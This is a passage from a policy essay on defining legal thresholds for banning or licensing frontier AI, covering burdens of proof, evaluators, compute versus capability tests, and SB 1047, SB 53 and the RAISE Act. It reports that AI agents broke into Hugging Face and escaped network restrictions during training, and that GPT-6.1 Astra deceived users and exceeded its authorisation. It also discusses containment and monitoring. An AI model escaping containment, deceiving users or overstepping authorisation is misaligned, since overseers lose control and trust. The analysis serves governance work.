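| A regulator must show that the model is more likely than not above it | Probably allowed | Banned |
| A prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model is above it | Allowed | Open to dispute |

The last entry is open to dispute because the Critical definition requires working attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, or new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets. The expert-led tests that OpenAI described on 1 September covered a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. A defence lawyer would ask whether two systems count as "many", and whether the experts' guidance counts as human help. The company's announcement would probably persuade a jury anyway. But its lawyers would not have let it publish either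 statement if a criminal ban had been in force.

The right burden depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a model is over the threshold, H the expected harm from wrongly allowing it and B the benefit lost by wrongly forbidding it. Forbidding the model is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which means when

p > B ÷ (B + H).

If H is as large as B, the regulator should forbid the model once it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If H is 99 times B, a 1 per cent chance of danger is enough, and "cannot rule out" is a good reason to stop. Criminal courts require much stronger evidence because a mistaken conviction puts an innocent person in prison. An official could therefore have been right to halt Astra on 7 August on evidence too weak to justify a criminal conviction.

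However, no number of failed tests proves that a model lacks an ability. A developer who bears the burden of proving this can't meet it unless the regulator specifies what evidence is enough, such as 300 failures on a named test with a named budget. Without such a rule, officials could refuse any large model they felt uneasy about. The law would then hardly be a capability test, although that may suit supporters of a general halt.

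OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests a different burden. A company would pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, and the first criteria would concern whether people can monitor the model. A developer can show an inspector a monitoring system, but showing that safeguards are sufficient also means proving a negative, that nobody can get round them. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator would still have to decide whether the remaining 8.5 per cent was acceptable.

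### Choosing the fact-finder

Developers know their models best because they have the training records, the engineers who are best at getting results out of the model, and versions that don't refuse. They also lose the most from a bad result. OpenAI did announce that Astra had reached Critical, but it faced delays and extra safeguards, whereas under a ban it would have lost the product. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on estimated risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, and limits on test scores create the same incentive.

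OpenAI also writes the rules it applies. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after Astra neared the Critical level. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and called for a halt to development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

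Government evaluators have no product to sell, and AISI publishes the limitations of its tests along with the results. Since *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), American prosecutors have generally had to bring the analyst behind a forensic report to court for questioning, and a civil servant who built the test could answer those questions well. But the government needs the developer's cooperation to test a version of the model without refusals. Its tests must also keep up with improving models. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and then found that two new models substantially exceeded both trends. A government can also lose interest in finding violations after an election.

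Secret test questions are a problem for any fact-finder. Evaluators keep the questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but a defendant has a strong claim to see the evidence against it. A judge could allow only the company's lawyers and outside experts to see the questions. If the company's engineers also needed to see them to explain the result, the evaluators would have to write a new test for the next model.

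The industry currently favours independent evaluators as a compromise. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, and they don't want AI companies to own evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol three months earlier shows why they care about editorial control. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report and could have blocked conclusions that rested on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

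Anthropic's arrangement is stronger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six evaluators may publish without the company's consent. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information that the two sides agreed on in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the company has redacted too much. The evaluators don't ordinarily see the model's architecture, because they may also work for competitors.

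OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups in November. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team and can choose which employees the team interviews. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A court could order the employees to testify, so a legal power to obtain evidence would be more useful than any of these contracts.

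Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer, as auditors do. One claim in the OpenAI agreement is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Testing specific claims suits a court better than giving an overall impression of safety, since each side knows what it has to support or rebut. Embedded evaluators also have the advantage of seeing a model before it is finished.

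Independent evaluators have their own weaknesses as witnesses, since there are few of them and they depend on companies for access to the next model. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them over close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. A defence lawyer would certainly raise this. For a ban, a government laboratory with the power to demand access looks like the best of the three as the official fact-finder, with independent evaluators giving a second opinion and the developer free to challenge both.

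### Drugs and aircraft

Supporters of capability rules can reply that society already relies on contestable tests when lives are at stake. American drug companies usually pay for the trials used to decide whether they may sell a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can comment on the design in advance, examine the data and inspect the clinics. Those trials rely on small samples, arguable measures of success and the same 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The FDA also accepts that trials can't prove a side effect is absent. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, and regulators sometimes withdraw drugs after rarer side effects appear.

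Drug approval is a good example of how uncertain tests can support regulation. The comparison works best for a licence, because a drug company has the burden of proof and the agency can ask for another trial. It is a much weaker defence of a criminal ban, where the government has the burden. A model can also gain abilities after testing when somebody connects a new tool to it, whereas a pill in a pharmacy contains the same molecule as the pill in the trial. And if a regulator approves a model by mistake and the developer releases its weights, nobody can recall them.

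Aviation is a worse match. Nobody uses test flights to show that an aircraft meets the American limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, because showing it at 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts and the number of backups, but there are no known failure rates for a model's individual weights. The Frontier Model Forum points out that AI also lacks aviation's historical data and well-understood ways of failing.

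Nuclear safety offers a more useful precedent because it uses two limits. Koessler and colleagues cite British rules under which a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The hundredfold gap between these limits leaves room for judgement. An AI regulator could similarly refuse models whose test results clearly exceed a threshold, approve those that fall far below it and examine the rest more closely.

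The biology trial shows that researchers can use the methods of drug testing. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, had an independent statistician assign people to groups, and kept the assessors from knowing who had used AI. Four people succeeded in one group and five in the other. Given that result, a prosecutor would have to drop the case, while a drug regulator would ask for a bigger trial and keep the product off the market in the meantime, with the company bearing the cost of the delay.

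## Testing before and after training

A drug company can leave a pill in a warehouse while it runs another trial, and the pill harms nobody. Supporters of compute caps doubt that an AI company can store a trained model as safely. Their argument for writing a ban as a compute limit has four steps:

1. Nobody knows what a model can do until its developer has trained it.
2. A trained model can do harm before its release, because someone may steal it, it may escape, or the company's own staff may use it.
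3. A ban on dangerous models therefore has to take effect before training.
4. Before training, an inspector can check only the inputs, and compute is the easiest input to count.

MIRI thinks that by the time anyone can measure a model's capabilities "it might be too late", because a dangerous system may be impossible to contain. *Legal Considerations* agrees that capabilities generally can't be measured until after training, but concludes only that this makes it difficult to regulate development by capability. It argues that regulators can still act between the end of training and release. They disagree about whether a finished model is safe to keep on a company's own computers.

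### How well developers can forecast ability

Developers can forecast some results precisely. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI describes predicting the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and the share of a set of short programming problems it would solve from models trained with at most a thousandth. But extrapolation would have failed on another test in the report, called hindsight neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 answered nearly every question correctly.

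A ban would need forecasts of particular dangerous abilities, and those abilities are more like the betting test than the loss. MIRI points out that a loss figure means nothing until someone connects it to a real ability, and mentions two ways to do so. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) ask how much text a reader would need to tell that a model wrote it rather than a person. Other researchers look for a correlation between compute and benchmark scores.

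*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) tested six forecasting methods on 38 existing models. The method it used to predict agent performance starts from a model's release date, estimates its rating in head-to-head comparisons judged by people, and converts the rating into a benchmark score. The paper forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would fix 87 per cent of the software bugs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and that agents with little elicitation would fix 54 per cent. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast for the best agents was close, if slightly high.

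However, a method that starts from a date gives the same result for every developer planning a release that month. A legislature could use it to estimate roughly where the industry will be, but it wouldn't help an inspector decide which of two planned projects to forbid. The 33-point gap between the two forecasts also comes from elicitation, which mostly happens after training. Fixing bugs is also a different skill from breaking into a power grid.

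Developers rarely publish forecasts of dangerous abilities before they train a model, so outsiders have little to compare with the results. OpenAI based its August warning that Astra might have reached the Critical level on tests of a model that already existed. AISI does publish trends in cyber ability, but two new models exceeded its forecast soon after AISI had raised it.

A developer can predict a planned model's general performance fairly well and put rough odds on a particular danger. People who think the danger is enormous may find rough odds enough to justify a prohibition, but they would then have to forbid nearly every large training run, and a low compute cap would do that with less dispute.

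Forecasting might improve under a ban. MIRI says that if a halt had effectively stopped progress on algorithms and data, researchers could perhaps make solid predictions from scaling laws. Regulators could then set the threshold with more confidence.

### Testing partway through

During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, which evaluators can test. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the companies whose policies it compared typically planned evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. Early versions of these policies spaced the tests by effective compute, or compute adjusted for better methods. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for a test at every doubling, Anthropic's for one at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for one at every sixfold increase.

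The spacing between tests determines how far a model can exceed a forbidden capability level before anyone notices. In a steady 90-day run, testing at every fourfold increase in compute could mean a test on about day 22 and another at the end, with 67 days between them. On the trend Epoch AI found for hard science questions, a fourfold increase in compute adds about seven points, and a doubling adds fewer than four. Abilities that rise this gradually would seldom surprise a regulator who tested at every doubling.

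The later stages of training are harder to cover with tests scheduled by compute. In Epoch's illustration, reinforcement learning adds only 10 per cent to the total compute despite its large effect, so a schedule based on raw compute would not require any tests during that stage. Effective compute is supposed to solve this, but the developer has to know how much a new method improves the model before it can work out when to test. It would be better for a law to require tests every few days during reinforcement learning, regardless of the compute used.

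Tests on checkpoints also underestimate what the finished model can do. A half-trained network hasn't learned to follow instructions or use tools, so evaluators must provide some of that training themselves, and the developer will later do it better. Passing a checkpoint test is therefore weak evidence that the final model will be legal. A failed test is much more useful, because the developer can stop training before spending most of the money and before the model becomes more capable.

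### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The breach reached the computers that run the company's live services, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the model that reached outside systems as unreleased. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

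The July breach shows that a model can harm outsiders before its release, so a law that first applies at release applies too late to prevent some harms. The September incident did much less damage, but it happened during training, so a test required as soon as training finished would have come too late to prevent it.

Models can also fail during ordinary use inside a company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and gave to a limited number of staff. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

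These events are weaker evidence for a compute cap, because better containment might have prevented both break-outs. OpenAI responded mainly by improving containment, and now says that frontier training should have no live internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The events are not evidence about theft, which depends on a company's security against outsiders. They also don't establish MIRI's claim that a dangerous system may be impossible to contain, since OpenAI could still stop the agents when it discovered the break-outs.

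MIRI could reply that these were the easy cases, because the agents that got out were far from superintelligent and more capable ones would find more gaps. OpenAI concluded from the July breach that it should not rely only on sandboxing (isolating models from other computers) to contain highly capable models. How much this matters depends on which ability a law forbids. A company can probably contain a model that helps novices make weapons until an evaluator has finished testing it, but supporters of a ban on superintelligence have good reason not to count on containing a superintelligent model that long.

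The rules in force focus on a later stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated under the California and EU laws, applies its risk process to models the company has deployed externally. It also covers internal use, but only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

### Judging what developers expect and intend

Legislators can move a capability test earlier by basing it on what the developer should have foreseen. An early version of California's SB 1047 did this with the phrase "could reasonably be expected". A court would ask what a competent developer would have predicted from its smaller runs, its previous model and published trends. A developer couldn't avoid the ban by refusing to make a forecast, which is an advantage over a ban that requires knowledge.

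The clause works best for general performance, where forecasts are good. In a trial over a particular danger, each side would bring its own forecaster, and the jury would already know how the model turned out. Few jurors would believe that nobody could have predicted the danger. Defendants would argue that they had been convicted for failing to guess, and American courts might well agree if the statute did not specify a forecasting method.

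An agency could define the limit in terms of perplexity, as OpenAI proposes for shared thresholds. Developers can forecast perplexity well because it is calculated from the loss, and they can track it throughout a training run. A developer could submit its predicted curve before training and stop if the model did better than predicted. But perplexity would still not capture gains from reasoning.

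Executive Order 14110 moved the test earlier by placing reporting duties on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" the models it covered. Intent is fairly easy to prove when the law defines the model by compute, because a company that plans to use 10^26 operations has to order chips and set a budget. Intent to build a dangerous capability is harder to prove unless the company advertises it. A ban on intending to build superintelligence would catch a start-up that announced this goal but had only fifty chips, and might miss a large laboratory that described the same goal differently. Requiring a concrete step, such as booking a cluster above a stated size, would spare the start-up, but the ban would then depend mainly on compute.

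### Permission in stages

A regulator can decide separately on each stage of a project. OpenAI already divides its work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. In August it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's 2025 framework also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. When Astra looked likely to reach that level, OpenAI kept a significant number of workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems.

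OpenAI makes these decisions about itself, whereas a law would give them to someone else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He does not propose the kind of ban MIRI wants, because he thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that companies would have to assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Regulators could block training or deployment above certain capability thresholds if safety had not improved to match. Amodei prefers this to compute caps, but gives no values for the thresholds.

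Amodei's proposal still needs an answer to the timing problem, because a regulator can't find that a model has crossed a capability threshold before the model exists. Testing the model's predecessor is part of the answer. Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a much more capable model could not help develop the next frontier models, except in safety work. Evaluators could use that time to study the current model before it contributed to its successor. Anthropic has begun a trial with a 14-day waiting period, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

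A full test of one model is probably the best evidence available before training the next, but the two can perform very differently. Astra scored about eight times as high on ARC-AGI-3 as GPT-5.6 Sol had a few months earlier with the same software. An agency that had approved Astra's training based on Sol's score would have needed further tests during training.

### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries and discuss it mainly as a way to justify deployment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies it to development, which it defines to include designing, training and fine-tuning a model.

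On 28 September 2026, eight days after the chatbot incident, OpenAI adopted a version of this idea. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes them harder to complete for AI than for an aircraft or a reactor.

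The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the documentation would cover:

- Training should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks.
- Developers should track whether the model recognises tests, and block further progress above a set level.
- They should attack their own containment, using checkpoints from frontier runs, to find gaps.
- They should keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter.
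- Live monitoring should alert a person and pause a run automatically before it leads to harm.

Most of this is evidence about safeguards, and an inspector can check much of it before the run continues. That contradicts the last step of the timing argument, that compute is the only thing anyone can examine in advance. For example, an inspector can find out whether the training cluster is connected to the internet without knowing how capable the model will be.

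But the guidelines cover reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training, so a capable base model already exists by the time anyone has to write the document. They also don't cover internal or external deployment. Testing containment against existing models may not show much about how well it would hold a stronger one. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape its research systems, but the model it is about to train may be stronger than all of them. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks carrying out the plan in full would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice, but doesn't know whether it would be enough.

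In law, a required safety case would be a licence condition. The developer would carry the burden of proof, and a regulator could reject a weak argument without showing that the model was dangerous. To turn this requirement into a ban, the legislature would have to say that no safety case is acceptable for certain systems, and it would still need to define those systems.

### Abilities that appear after the check

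A check before training can't detect abilities that a model gains later from tools, fine-tuning or more computation on each answer, so a developer could comply with a compute cap in good faith and still have a prohibited system a year later.

One pre-training run can also produce several models. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it deceived users about its actions more than its predecessor did, and tended to go beyond what they had authorised. According to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build future versions of GPT-6 from it. A compute check before pre-training would have been applied once, to the base model, and would not have revealed the faults in 6.1 or how its successors might behave.

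Regulators can partly deal with this by requiring new tests after a substantial update or a new way of connecting copies of a model, and by keeping the power to withdraw permission. Withdrawal is practical when customers reach a model through the developer's servers. When a developer releases weights for download, testing has to come before release, and it should include the fine-tuning and tools that an outsider could readily add.

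The table sets out what each kind of check can do at each point in a model's life.

| Moment | Compute | Capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | Can forbid the run in advance | Forecasts only, poor for particular dangers | Can check security and containment plans |
| During pre-training | Running total from chip records | Checkpoint tests, which understate the final model | Can test containment against checkpoints |
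| During reinforcement learning | Weak guide, since a small increase may matter a lot | Frequent tests can catch rapid gains | Matter most, since agents are acting |
| Internal use | No further check unless the law counts compute spent on answers | Full evaluation possible | Monitoring and limits on access |
| After release | Covers only further training | Repeat tests for new tools and methods | Work only while the developer controls the model |

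Compute is the only one of the three that can set a firm limit before pre-training in a ban meant to ensure that a superintelligence never exists. A capability test can stop a project partway, which is early enough if the company can contain the danger while the evaluators work. If the model itself could defeat containment, even a good checkpoint test may come too late, so the compute limit has to be low enough that no run gains that ability between tests.

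## The criteria in California, New York and Illinois bills

Nearly all the bills drafted in California, New York and Illinois start from a threshold of 10^26 operations. The laws require developers above that threshold to write a safety plan, report incidents or file a form, but they do not ban a class of models. Some drafts would also have barred a developer from training, using or releasing a particular model that posed an unreasonable risk, but none of those provisions survives.

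### SB 1047 as introduced

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", or one that "could reasonably be expected" to perform similarly on common benchmarks. This second, equivalent-capability criterion covered models that fell below the compute threshold but performed like those above it.

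The wording had two faults. Read literally, the first half covered only models trained in 2024, so a model trained with 10^27 operations in 2026 would have had to qualify under the second half. The second half required "similar" performance, so a lawyer could argue that a much better model wasn't similar. A court enforcing a safety duty would probably have rejected both arguments, but a defendant facing a criminal ban might have won with them.

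Another clause covered a model that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability, so a developer couldn't avoid coverage by making its model do badly on a single test.

Developers could claim an exemption, called a positive safety determination, if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. The hazards included weapons that cause mass casualties and cyberattacks that do $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The exemption worked in three steps:

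1. Before training, the developer decided whether it could exclude a hazardous capability. If so, it certified this under penalty of perjury and avoided the main duties.
2. If not, it had to secure the model's weights, make sure it could shut the model down and write a safety protocol. It could not start training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
3. After training, it tested the model and could claim the exemption then.

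The bill defined a hazardous capability by comparison with a world in which nobody had access to a covered model. This baseline serves the same purpose as OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline.

A developer could also claim the exemption if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that was already exempt. This let developers of weaker models rely on another company's testing of a large model, but one mistaken determination could have exempted every weaker model too. It would not have helped a developer at the frontier, whose model would be better than any exempt one. That developer would have had to swear that a model it hadn't built yet lacked certain abilities.

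In June 2024 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed removing the exemption, which the bill by then called a limited duty exemption. The final bill has no such exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have had the same duties and could not have avoided them by proving a negative.

### How "or" became "and"

The version the California Senate passed in May 2024 corrected the faults in the definition. As *Legal Considerations* quotes it, the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match or beat a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The second clause in effect set a compute threshold that fell as methods improved.

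Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the Assembly amended it repeatedly. By 3 July, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), a covered model had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The amendments had also removed the equivalent-capability clause.

Adding a second condition with "or" widens a definition, because a model needs to meet only one of the two. A compute threshold joined by "or" to a capability test would also cover small models with dangerous capabilities. Adding a condition with "and" narrows the definition. The final version of SB 1047 required a model to exceed both a compute threshold and a training-cost threshold, so it excluded models that exceeded the compute threshold but cost less to train, even if they were dangerous.

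The May wording would have guarded against underinclusion by covering efficient models as methods improved, and the final wording against overinclusion by exempting large models as computing became cheaper. The table shows the smallest amount of training compute that each wording would have covered, using Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations in 2024 and assuming that the price halves every two years.

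| Year | May wording, if methods improve threefold a year | May wording, if they improve sixfold a year | Final wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 5.7 × 10^26 |

The critics' concern was reasonable, because by 2028 the May wording would have covered a model that cost $860,000 at 2024 prices, or $54,000 at the faster rate of improvement. University departments would have had to write safety protocols for ordinary research. But the final wording would have exempted a model trained with five times the bill's compute threshold.

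Cost estimates also differed. Foley & Lardner treated $100 million and 10^26 operations as roughly equivalent. *Legal Considerations* estimated that a run of that size cost more than $100 million, so the cost clause would change nothing in the short term. By Heim and Koessler's estimate, the clause would from the start have exempted models trained with between 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

The final bill required a state agency to update the compute figure starting in 2027, but the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that the agency couldn't change the dollar amounts. If the agency had lowered the compute figure to 10^25 operations, a model would still have needed $100 million of computing to qualify. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, the agency could have changed the law to cover fewer models but not more.

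*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned's note for clients of the law firm Fenwick, describes SB 1047 as covering a model that meets either the compute test or the cost test, but the July and final versions required both. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly did join the same two numbers with "or", so it would have continued to cover every model above 10^26 operations however cheap computing became.

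The May wording is much better suited to a ban meant to hold the forbidden level of ability steady. Its threshold falls automatically as methods improve, an adjustment Aguirre wants an international agency to make by hand. However, the developer, the inspector and the judge would each need an estimate of how fast methods have improved, and the two rates in the table give thresholds for 2028 that differ by a factor of sixteen. The final wording is easier to apply, but under a ban it would allow increasingly dangerous models each year, because cheaper chips and better methods would both let developers build more capable models without crossing the threshold.

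### The fine-tuning test

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, that many operations cost $21 million.

This test mainly decided who was responsible. Suppose a company downloads a covered model and fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25 operations. The result is a derivative, and the original developer still has to take reasonable care that it doesn't cause critical harm. If the company uses 4 × 10^25 operations, it becomes a developer and has to write its own safety protocol. To apply the test, the company only has to count its own operations and know that the original model was covered. Under the European Commission's one-third rule, it would need to know how much compute the original took.

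The fine-tuning test didn't cover a developer whose starting model was below the compute threshold. For example, a company could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and add 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.4 × 10^26. The bill didn't make clear whether the two stages should be added together for the main test. It also defined fine-tuning as exposing a model to "additional data", and a lawyer could argue that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, doesn't do that.

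The definition of a derivative was faulty too. It included a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars to remove its refusals was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The drafters presumably meant the cost to describe the threshold, not the copy, and a judge would probably have read it that way.

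### Unreasonable risk and the veto

California's final bill allowed developers to train a covered model if they first secured it, made sure they could shut it down and published a redacted safety protocol. But they could not release the model, or use it for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or help cause a critical harm. This clause was the closest the bill came to a ban. Compute and cost thresholds determined which models were covered, but whether a developer could use or release one depended on the open-ended "unreasonable risk" standard.

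The February version would have applied that standard before training, when the developer could only forecast what the model might do. By August the bill applied it to a finished model that the developer had tested. A tested model is easier to judge, but applying the standard at that stage is too late to prevent any danger from storing a finished model.

The attorney general could have sued for up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. If that compute cost $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million.

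Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047*. He wrote in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, yet would have applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted regulation to be based on evidence of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

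His first objection is that the threshold was underinclusive. The legislature had made this worse by removing the equivalent-capability clause to satisfy people who found the bill too broad. Restoring the clause would have helped with small general-purpose models but not with a specialised biology program, because the clause compared models on general benchmarks.

The objection about where a model is used fits poorly with the bill's purpose. Use in a hospital or a bank matters a great deal for risks like discrimination or bad advice, but much less for the risk that a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, because a criminal can misuse a model that most customers use to write emails.

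### Four kinds of threshold

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on a new law. The group released a draft in March 2025, on which Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, were among those who commented, and published the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. The report sorts thresholds by what they measure:

- the developer, for example its number of employees
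- the cost of building the model, which includes the compute used in training
- the model itself, for example its benchmark scores
- the model's impact, for example its number of commercial users.

It finds compute the most attractive cost measure for now, but favors combining it with other measures for most purposes. It expresses caution about generic tests of the developer. Headcount, for instance, is a poor indicator of AI activity, since a supermarket chain has far more employees than most AI laboratories.

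SB 1047 moved from a mix of cost and model tests to cost tests alone. The next bill, SB 53, combined a cost test with a developer test. Newsom signed it in September 2025. According to Center Forward (2026), it requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

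According to Michelle Lopes Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation (general-purpose) model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest rules apply only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million. The operation count includes later training, so a model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and given another 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning now exceeds the threshold. SB 53 therefore closed one of SB 1047's gaps without an equivalent-capability clause.

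SB 53 left open the gap that Newsom had complained about most. It covers only foundation models, so it excludes specialised models of any size, whereas SB 1047 covered any kind of model that met the compute and cost tests.

Maldonado argues that the threshold, which first appeared in the Biden order, has no strong technical basis. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to exceed it, in February 2025, and she cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If most of those models come from a dozen large developers that already have safety plans, the extra burden is modest, whereas a ban at the same threshold would forbid all of them.

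### Regulating the developer

Revenue is a better test than headcount and is hard to evade, because companies don't want to earn less. But it would still miss some important companies. A new laboratory that had raised $2 billion from investors, sold nothing and trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer under SB 53, but not a large one. A bank with $600 million in revenue that trained the same model would count as large, even if it earned nothing from AI.

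Dean Ball, who has criticized compute thresholds, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan make a more general case for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They propose regulating frontier AI companies instead of particular models or uses, and identifying those companies by something like their yearly spending on AI research and development. Spending is a better measure than revenue here because it would include laboratories with no customers and exclude most banks.

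Many of the risks come from company-wide problems, such as poor security, reckless internal use and pressure on employees to keep quiet, which affect everything a laboratory builds. A company test also avoids the question of which computation to count towards which model. If OpenAI is covered in any case, it doesn't matter whether GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

A duty on large developers would miss a small company that builds something dangerous, perhaps by distilling a larger model. It might still cover the company that trained the larger model.

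A test based on a developer's revenue can't define what a ban forbids, because if superintelligence is too dangerous to build, it is too dangerous for a company of any size to build. A ban limited to companies with more than $500 million in revenue would also lead researchers to move to smaller ones. Inspectors could still use the test to decide which companies to watch when enforcing a ban.

### New York's RAISE Act

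New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) borrowed the cost clause from SB 1047 and added a test for distillation. A frontier model was one of two things:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million
- a model made by distilling such a model, at a compute cost above $5 million.

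The bill based training cost on average American cloud prices at the start of training, so a company couldn't report a lower cost by using its own cheap chips. The bill counted only the cost of the final training run.

At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the distillation clause covered models far below the main threshold. But applying it required a judgement about capability, because the bill defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A smaller model that keeps 97 per cent of the larger one's abilities is probably similar, but one that keeps 80 per cent might not be. The definition also mentioned only supervised learning, so a developer could argue that it excluded reinforcement learning in which the larger model scores the smaller one's attempts.

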